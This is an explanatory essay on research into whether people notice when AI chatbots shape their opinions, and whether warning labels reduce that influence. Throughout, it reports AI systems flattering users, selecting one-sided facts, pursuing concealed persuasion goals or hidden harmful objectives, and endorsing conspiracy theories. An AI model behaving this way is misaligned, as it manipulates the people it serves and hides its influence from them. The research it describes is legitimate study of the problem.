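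The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, separated the effect of one-sided facts from that of validation. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed with the user, without giving facts. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme, and validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment. A person who has learned to distrust flattery could therefore still miss the selective facts, which influence her views more. An assistant that stopped complimenting her but still chose facts to suit her would be less pleasant to use, but could harden her opinion nearly as much.

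Agreement also produces a change that is harder to notice than a reversal. Someone who supports gun control and goes from fairly sure to very sure has no contradiction to explain, as she would if she had come to oppose it. The facts in the chat also make her confidence seem well founded. She may conclude that she has become better informed, which would be true if the facts had been a fair sample.

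### Advice that sounds fair

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues concerned personal disputes. The team first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, counting only answers that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with 51 per cent of them.

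Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either defended or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the defending model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical model, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The critical model pushed people the other way, so these gaps combine the effects of two slanted models. The team had no neutral comparison because participants often took even neutral replies as approval.

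Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants described an agreeable model and a critical one as objective at the same rate, and concludes that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The researchers looked for comments about objectivity in participants' written reflections on the conversation, and found them in 7 per cent of those on the agreeable model and 8 per cent of those on the critical one. More than nine in ten participants didn't mention objectivity, and many of them may have had an opinion about it.

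This might also explain an apparent conflict with Rathje and colleagues, whose participants saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. Asking someone how biased a chatbot was prompts her to think about bias, whereas counting spontaneous comments captures only what she was already thinking about. The subject matter also differed. People expect opponents in politics, but they may accept criticism about a quarrel with a friend as honest advice.

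The wording of an AI's replies can make them sound fairer than they are. In Stanford University's example, a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This excused the deception without telling him that he was right, so a reader watching for open flattery would find little to object to.

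Under some conditions, people do notice that an AI is agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants had short, unlabelled conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, and chose which one to keep talking to. A majority (54.6 per cent) chose the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So at least some participants could tell the AIs apart when they had all three to compare, and many of those who chose the agreeable one may have known that they weren't choosing it for its objectivity. The parent talks to only one assistant at a time and so can't make this comparison.

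### Misremembering the earlier view

If the parent does become suspicious and asks herself whether her opinion has changed since March, she has to compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking then. That memory may have changed along with her opinion.

In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) tested whether people notice when their opinions change. They asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays arguing against their own position. The researchers then asked some of them for their current opinion, and asked others to recall what they had said the week before. Students who felt they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. Among these students, those asked to recall their earlier opinion placed it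 about where the others placed their current one, so they seemed not to notice that their views had changed.

The essay task closely resembles writing with a slanted assistant, and Jakesch and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. They waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion beforehand can make people stick to it. They had assigned people to the assistants at random, so the groups' original opinions should have been about equal. Yet the assistants shifted participants' recollections of those opinions by 14 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied), compared with about 20 per cent for their current opinions. The effect on recollections is small and comes from a question the researchers included for another purpose, but it suggests that a participant who compared her present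 opinion with her remembered one would have seen only part of the change.

It also slightly weakens another of their results. The researchers divided participants by whether the assistant agreed with them, and found that 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other noticed the bias. But they had only these recollections to divide people by, and some people whom the assistant had persuaded would have remembered agreeing with it all along.

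Experiments on *choice blindness* show how readily people accept a false record of their own opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Lars Hall, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked Swedish voters during a general election campaign which side they intended to vote for, and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers used sleight of hand to change enough answers to place each voter in the opposing coalition, then asked the voters to explain those answers. The voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent of the voters accepted the altered overall score as their own. Afterwards, up to 48 per cent were open to voting for the other coalition.

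Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that the shift could last at least a week, and that it was larger when people had given arguments for the answer they thought was theirs. Neither study involved an AI, and the deception was much cruder than anything in an answer about the school calendar would be. But many assistants now keep notes on their users. If one wrongly told the parent that she had always had doubts about the four-day week and asked her to explain them, these results suggest that she might well do so.

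### Giving the wrong reason

Even someone who knows that her opinion changed may be wrong about the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977), the classic source, describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

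Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their judgements, as an outsider would, from common-sense ideas about what usually causes such judgements, rather than observing the causes directly. They cited cases where outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. On this account, a person can be right about the cause only when it happens to be a plausible one.

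Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that the shoppers may have been telling the truth. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. If they tended to keep the later pair when two seemed equally good, they would choose more often from the right-hand end. Each shopper would then have chosen by comparing quality, as she reported, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order of the comparisons.

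This objection changes the explanation of the parent's problem, but it doesn't help her much. Even if she is right that the six studies convinced her, examining her own reasoning can't show her that the assistant left out the other four.

Knowing that the assistant is biased doesn't solve this either, because she may think the bias affects only other people. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. Stanford students rated themselves as less prone to several common biases than the average American. In a follow-up, the researchers had participants compare their own qualities with other people's, then told them that most people rate themselves too favourably in such comparisons. Only about a quarter admitted doing this. The rest said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

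Cheng and colleagues found something similar in one of their experiments with AI advice. They gave 801 people the same replies, but told half of them that a person had written the replies and the other half that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice as lower quality, but the agreeable replies affected their judgement of who was in the right about as much under either label. A participant could therefore be correct in saying that she distrusted the advice because it came from an AI, even though her distrust hadn't protected her from its influence.

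Dan Jurafsky, that study's senior author, draws the same distinction in Stanford University's account of it. He thinks users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

### Beyond a single session

Nearly all of this evidence comes from encounters lasting a few minutes. The writing task in Jakesch and colleagues' study took 5.9 minutes on average, and neither they nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues checked whether the shift in views lasted for weeks. Both teams also made their assistants much more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. This probably exaggerates the shift, and may also exaggerate how many people would notice a bias in normal use, since a slight bias should be harder to spot than a strong one. This one-sidedness is less of a problem in Cheng and colleagues' study, where the agreeable model endorsed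 users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

The best evidence on longer use is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging one. Among people with the agreeable AI, certainty about their opinions stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and it wasn't significantly higher than among people with the neutral AI. The agreeable AI didn't reduce intellectual humility either. This is some reassurance that small effects don't have to add up over repeated conversations, but the AI kept no memory between conversations, and the study covered personal advice, not disputed facts. It also didn't examine whether people knew that the AI had influenced them.

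People's feelings about talking to others did change. Those with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others over the three weeks. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with an agreeable AI made people feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Friends are among the few people who might remember what the parent used to think about the four-day week, but they can only point out the change if she still brings the subject up.

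*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on ordinary use at a large scale. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used an automated tool that protected users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, lead her to hand moral judgements to the AI, or lead her to let it make decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

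Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Examples included an AI confirming a user's elaborate belief that others were persecuting him. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people who send in ratings may have changed.

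These figures don't measure how often an AI shapes people's views without their noticing. The researchers saw individual conversations and had no measure of what users believed before or after, so they mostly recorded the potential for harm. A calm answer that reports six studies on school calendars and omits four would probably not count as severe or attract any attention. The 1.5 million conversations therefore provide much more evidence about dramatic cases than about cases like the parent's.

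The users' ratings are more relevant to whether a person can tell that an AI has shaped her views. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the researchers flagged as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the users knew what they were getting and liked it. It could also mean that they saw nothing wrong at the time. A rating given at the end of a chat can't show which explanation is right.

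Some users later recognised the influence after sending personal messages that the AI had drafted for them. They regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They could reread the messages and see that the words weren't their own. Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and acted on them. A person can't inspect a belief in the same way to see where it came from, and rereading the chat would help only a user who had already begun to doubt what the AI told her.

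## Does it help to tell people that the AI may be biased?

People who never doubt what an AI told them have no reason to check it, and a label or warning before the conversation could give them one. Researchers have tested many such notices. Some had no measurable effect, while others cut the AI's influence by half or more. Most of these experiments measured only how far people's views moved, and someone whose views move less doesn't necessarily end up with more accurate ones.

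### Labels that only identify an AI

The simplest notice tells people that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read a short argument by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model wrote the argument, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100. The average shift differed by 0.11 points between readers given the AI label and those given no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

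Knowing that an AI had written a calm, factual argument didn't change how far it moved readers. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. Many of them wouldn't have guessed otherwise, since only 31 per cent of the readers without a label thought that an AI had written the text.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label disclosing this in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for a set position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Attitudes moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent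 one. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

### Disclosing the purpose

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't have adjusted its arguments to match. People who saw the card argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were barely angrier than the others. They stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people without a label, so they hadn't stopped listening.

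A campaign would have to hand over its instructions for such a card, but anybody could give the warning that Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively, emphasising one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's stated view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift in participants' views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5).

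The reduction sounds less impressive in points, about two on a 100-point scale. But the percentage may understate how much persuasion the warnings prevented. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, with or without an AI. The model usually pushed in that same direction, so part of the measured shift was probably drift, which a warning can't prevent. Some warned participants may also have changed their minds but not wanted to admit it. The housing experiment guards against this a little, because its measure included choosing which of two organisations should receive $100. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

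Some participants in the Grok experiment were also told which way the AI would argue. This made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.50. The model argued against most people's stated views, so they would probably have discovered its direction from the first reply.

### Telling people that the AI is against their party

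Direction mattered much more in an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could while remaining truthful.

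Before the conversation, some Democrats read that the AI's training data leaned right, and some Republicans read that it leaned left. A stronger version of this message added true details about donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party. Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the milder message and 0.86 with the stronger one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent.

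Another group read an even-handed notice saying that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. The notice had no detectable effect. Many chatbots already display similar small print, so the result is discouraging for the parent whose assistant tells her only that it "may be biased".

### Labels in the middle of a conversation

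The largest reduction came from a system that labelled the AI's tactics as it used them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For instance, the AI might try to steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure it contained. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

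People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's objective, while people with DISARM moved 3.3, a reduction of 78 per cent. The DISARM group also trusted the AI's intentions much less, but their confidence in their final beliefs still rose by about 11 points, just as it did in the other group.

The labels in this experiment were unusually well informed, because the AI planned each tactic before it wrote and DISARM took the labels directly from those plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, an automated classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. A browser extension monitoring somebody else's chatbot would have the same trouble. The experiment also tested the notice, labels, explanations and summary together, so its result doesn't show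 which of them people needed.

### Lower trust, same influence

Some warnings change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

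Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again. Neither made people significantly less sure that they had been in the right or significantly more willing to make amends. The banners may still have a modest benefit. They reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting.

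Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, found a similar split in a much smaller study. Twenty-four people argued with a chatbot in virtual reality. When they learned that it could use heart-rate and pupil readings from their headsets, they rated it less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as far as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings.

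### Why some warnings work and others don't

The failed autocomplete warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment make the pattern harder to explain.

| Study | Task | What people learned | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Reading | An AI wrote the text | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | They were talking to an AI | None detected |
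| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | The AI's goal and instructions | About 50% smaller |
| Orchinik and Rand | Conversation | AI can persuade and select facts | 48% smaller |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation | AI may have some bias | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation | The AI leans against their party | 23–28% smaller |
| Smith and colleagues | Conversation | Each tactic and hidden incentive | 78% smaller |
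| Ibrahim and colleagues | Conversation | The AI may agree too readily | None detected |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing | The assistant is biased | None detected |

These experiments used different topics, models and measures, so the percentages are only a rough guide to which notice works best.

Conversation may give a warned person more opportunity to resist, because she can argue back. In the transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people did argue back, and those who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, because the assistant makes its case by suggesting the next few words of her own essay. But the sycophancy warnings failed in conversation too, so co-writing can't be the whole explanation. None of these studies tested the same warning on the same topic in both conversation and co-writing.

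Perhaps people resist someone who is trying to persuade them but make little allowance for a source that is merely biased. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closest to testing this, since two of their groups differed only in whether people saw a card showing the chatbot's purpose and instructions. But the card combined several disclosures, and the instruction to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal did. DiGiuseppe and Robison's milder message also worked, even though it described the bias as an inadvertent result of the training data and didn't mention any intention to persuade.

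Most of the results are better explained by the idea that people resist an AI when they think it is working against them. A party bias, a hidden incentive and a campaign's secret instructions all suggest an opponent, whereas an AI that agrees too readily sounds more like a friend. The parent might read that her assistant flatters her and still enjoy hearing that she is right about the school board. But one result counts against this explanation. It predicts that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure would work better on people who opposed the policy at the start, and they found no sign of that. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give everyone the same warning and vary whether the AI agrees with the user.

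Timing doesn't fully explain whether a warning works. Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the conversation and worked, while the sycophancy banner stayed on screen throughout and didn't. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared timings directly with 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them. Without a warning, people followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. A briefing beforehand didn't significantly reduce this, but alerts at the moment of steering reduced it to 53.7 per cent. When the alerts also required a written response, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from the figure with no warning or with alerts alone. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment suggests that alerts at the moment of steering are worth pursuing but can't establish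 that they work better than earlier warnings.

The alerts didn't make people noticeably better at spotting the steering. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged sycophancy in only 4 per cent of cases, although they complied with it more than with any other tactic, at 77 per cent. An alert may therefore change what someone does without teaching them to recognise the problem next time.

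### What an accurate correction requires

According to Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), to undo an unwanted influence on her judgement, a person has to be aware of the influence, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her judgement to make the correction. If she lacks any of these, she may correct too little or too much, or correct when nothing is wrong.

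The sycophancy banners made people aware that the AI might be biased, but perhaps gave them little motivation to correct for it, since few of us are eager to find out that we were wrong in a quarrel. Control is a problem even for a careful reader, who can choose to report a lower number on a survey but can't choose to find an argument less convincing.

None of the warnings told people the size of the influence. People who read the chatbot's instructions knew which policy it favoured, but they could not have known that a typical conversation moved people by 12.6 points. A notice could include that figure if somebody has tested the system. Even then, correcting by the average would be too much for some people and too little for others. If the developer had already adjusted the answer, a reader who applied the figure would also be correcting twice.

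When people aren't told how large the bias is, they seem to give the AI less weight overall. That helps protect them when the AI is misleading, but it also leads them to discount accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4 per cent of people who read no message abandoned the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the stronger partisan message. If the economists are right, the message left more people wrong about rent control and tax cuts.

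ChatGPT also had instructions to choose its arguments and tone for maximum effect, so a participant who sensed that it was trying to persuade her was right. But the message gave her a poor reason to resist, because the slant of a model's training data is very weak evidence of whether tax cuts pay for themselves.

### The missing experiment

The parent's case shows how a warning can reduce the influence of a biased system and still do harm. Suppose she starts at 40 on the 0-to-100 scale for how strongly the evidence points to harm. A fair account would score 60, and a slanted one 70. Without a warning, she adopts the score of whichever account she reads, but with a warning she moves only half as far.

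| | After the slanted account | After the fair account |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 70, which is 10 too high | 60, which is correct |
| Warned | 55, which is 5 too low | 50, which is 10 too low |

An experiment with only the slanted account would show that the warning halved her shift from 30 points to 15 and cut her error from 10 points to 5. But with the fair account, the same warning raises her error from zero to 10 points. The warning therefore reduces her average error only if more than two-thirds of the accounts she reads are slanted.

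The result depends on where she starts. If she started at 60, the fair account wouldn't move her, so the warning would halve her error after the slanted account without adding any after the fair one. A warning that discourages people from changing their minds protects those who were already right, and researchers can't identify those people by measuring only how much views change.

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to a slanted system or a fair one, and warn half the people in each group. It would use questions for which the researchers already had the whole body of evidence, as with the ten studies on the four-day week, so that they could measure how far each person's final view was from the one the evidence supports. A good warning would reduce people's errors with the slanted system and add few with the fair one. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings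 make people more discerning or only more sceptical. Smith and colleagues' experiment had no fair AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have dismissed fair advice just as readily.

Research on ordinary media is only partly encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about manipulative techniques made them better at telling reliable from unreliable content, without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies of training against emotional manipulation. The training helped people recognise the technique, but it improved their judgement of what was true only when the researchers added a reminder to think about accuracy. A chatbot warning could easily include such a reminder.

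### When the adviser responds to the warning

The persuader in these experiments stays the same whether or not people are warned, but a real one could react to the warning. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each had an adviser who had examined the jar closely, and some advisers earned more when the participant guessed high.

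Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. With the disclosure, the guessers discounted the advice by about $3 more, which didn't make up for the $4 the advisers had added, so their guesses ended up higher than they would have been without it.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate to offset that. He may also feel that exaggeration is more acceptable now that the other person knows about his interest. The first explanation could apply to a language model even if it feels nothing. A campaign that had to display a warning could instruct its chatbot to push harder, or try several versions and keep the one that most changed warned readers' views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't adapt because it had no record of who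 had seen the disclosure. The reduction from 12.6 points to 6.3 may therefore be larger than it would be with a determined campaign.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted his advice less but could feel more obliged to follow it, partly because they felt they should help him. They felt less pressure when someone else made the disclosure or when they could decide in private. Users may feel less pressure from a chatbot, which has no commission to lose, but the finding is a reason to prefer a notice from the browser or a regulator to one from the chatbot itself.

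### Hidden influence

Even if a notice doesn't make the parent more accurate, a persuader may still owe it to her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a reason in *Online Manipulation* (2019), where they define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades her offers reasons she can weigh. Someone who coerces her leaves her no acceptable alternative, but she knows he is doing it. A manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions, so she acts on his purposes while believing she is acting only on her own.

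This account fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results well. People who read the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, although everyone had talked to the same chatbot. It also explains why a label that says only "AI" seems inadequate, since such a label doesn't reveal the purpose that the campaign had concealed.

The account has trouble with influence that is manipulative but open. Suppose the advocate for the five-day week tells the parent that he will keep bringing up her son's last school report until she feels guilty enough to sign his petition. He has hidden nothing, but many people would still call this manipulation. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues that manipulators don't have to hide what they are doing, but that none of them care whether their influence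 helps the other person see what reasons she has.

Klenk's objection matters for regulation because, on his view, disclosure doesn't make every method acceptable. People who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points. If they moved because it gave them accurate and relevant facts, there is little to object to. If it gave them a one-sided selection, they had read on the card to expect this, but they still lacked the missing facts. A campaign could satisfy a disclosure rule and still leave the parent with only six of the ten studies.

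Relying on voluntary disclosure would also penalise honest campaigns, which would lose half their effect and some of their reputation while their rivals kept quiet. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit because a campaign could misreport its purpose. They suggest as a model the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how. The failure of DISARM's text-only classifier is a practical reason to require disclosure, because if outsiders can't reliably recognise the tactics from a conversation, the information has to come from whoever runs the system.

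### The developers' own rules

The large developers have published rules on influence. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses, so the advocate's tactic with the school report would be forbidden even if it were disclosed. Claude also must not pursue hidden agendas, and it should treat discomfort at disclosing how it is influencing someone as a sign that something has gone wrong.

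OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. This rule doesn't cover a campaign's agenda. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade people and conceal that it was doing so. Any other rules that applied didn't prevent it from shifting the views of the people it talked to.

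Rules against hidden agendas also do little about a lean that nobody intended, such as Claude Opus 4.8's lean towards Anthropic on the bubble question. A model can follow these rules and still not report a lean, because it can't detect it. Its developer can test for the lean with matched questions and tell the parent the results.

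## Can she reason her way back to an independent judgement?

Suppose nobody has published any tests of the parent's assistant. She has read an answer that cited six studies of the four-day week, all of which found harm, and she is now fairly sure that the change would hurt her son's learning. She has only her own reasoning to judge how far to trust that view. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem, usually about beliefs that come from upbringing or education rather than from an AI. Their work can help her decide when to doubt her view, but to decide what to believe instead, she needs information that didn't come from the assistant.

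### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Her view depends on what this assistant showed her.
2. An assistant with another lean would have left her with another view.
3. She has no reason untouched by the assistant to think it a better guide than the other one.
4. So she should be less confident in her view.

We can accept that her view depends on the assistant, since she started undecided and read nothing else. This would be less clear if she had also talked to a teacher who had worked a four-day week.

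Another assistant could have left her with a very different view. If studies err as often as in the earlier calculations, an undecided parent who takes six findings of harm at face value becomes 92 per cent confident that the harm is real. If the assistant had shown her only the four studies that found no harm, she would be 16 per cent confident. But for almost any belief we can imagine a source that would have talked her out of it, such as an assistant that lied. The comparison should worry her only if she could as easily have used the other assistant and would have trusted it as much.

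If she knows of a register of studies or an outside audit that favours this assistant, she would have a reason to prefer it that its own answers haven't influenced. It isn't enough that its answers have always seemed sensible to her, because earlier answers may have influenced what seems sensible.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless we also accept the rule that a person should lose confidence in a belief if she has no independent reason to trust its source. That rule would also cast doubt on most of what the parent learned from her schoolbooks, her newspaper and her mother. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether to accept it.

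### Causes and reasons

*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with White's belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so a belief isn't suspect just because something caused it. The parent's case is partly like this, since the six studies caused her belief and are real evidence of harm. But the bias in how they were selected has no bearing on whether the short week does harm.

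Philosophers call a factor that influences a belief without bearing on its truth an *irrelevant influence*. Vavova (2016) discusses a well-known example in *Irrelevant Influences*. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might hold his view because he had gone to Oxford.

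White argues that such discoveries don't give us reason for doubt by themselves, and that any reason for doubt comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this account, if the parent's neighbour used a different assistant and reached the opposite conclusion, the parent should worry because a sensible person disagrees with her. The difference in software gives her no further reason to worry.

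Vavova replies that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the lack of dissent would not reassure anyone who found out. This matters particularly for AI because many people use the same few assistants, and edits by models from different companies mostly shifted people's posts in the same direction. The parent and her neighbour might agree because both their assistants had the same bias.

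One could also dismiss the worry by appealing to *permissivism*, the view that one body of evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. If permissivism is true, the parent's view could be rational even though another assistant would have led her to a different one. Vavova answers that an influence may still have led someone to break her own standards of reasoning. A simpler answer in the parent's case is that permissivism doesn't apply, because the two assistants would have given her different evidence.

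### A good independent reason

Vavova proposes a test that is less demanding than the sceptic's rule. In her main example, you take part in an experiment, watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people. The data convince you so completely that you buy a puppy for your grandmother, who hates animals. Then the experimenters write to say that the video contained hidden cues, which primed half the viewers to read the data in a particular way. They can't tell you which half you were in.

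You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have escaped the priming. That would assume what is in doubt. The experimenter could reasonably say the same thing, because she has no evidence that anyone primed her. Everyone knows they might be under some hidden influence, but you have learned that there is a 50 per cent chance that you are.

Vavova's principle is that someone with good independent reason to think she is mistaken must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. The sceptic's rule is stricter: she must revise whenever she *lacks* independent reason to think she is right. Under Vavova's principle, the parent has to doubt her view if she learns that her assistant probably leaned, but not merely because assistants can lean.

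Suppose the company that makes her assistant sends a similar email, saying that for a month it gave half its users a version that picked six of the ten studies at random. The other half got a version that looked for six findings of harm and showed only those. The table gives each version's chance of producing the answer she read, which had six findings of harm.

| | If the harm is real | If it isn't |
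|---|---|---|
| Random version | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Slanted version | 63.3% | 16.6% |
| Average of the two | 34.0% | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 34.0 ÷ 8.5, or about 4, so her confidence should fall from 92 per cent to 80. She should also be 94 per cent sure that she had the slanted version, because the random one would rarely have shown six findings of harm and nothing else. Even if only one user in ten had received the slanted version, her confidence should still fall to 84 per cent.

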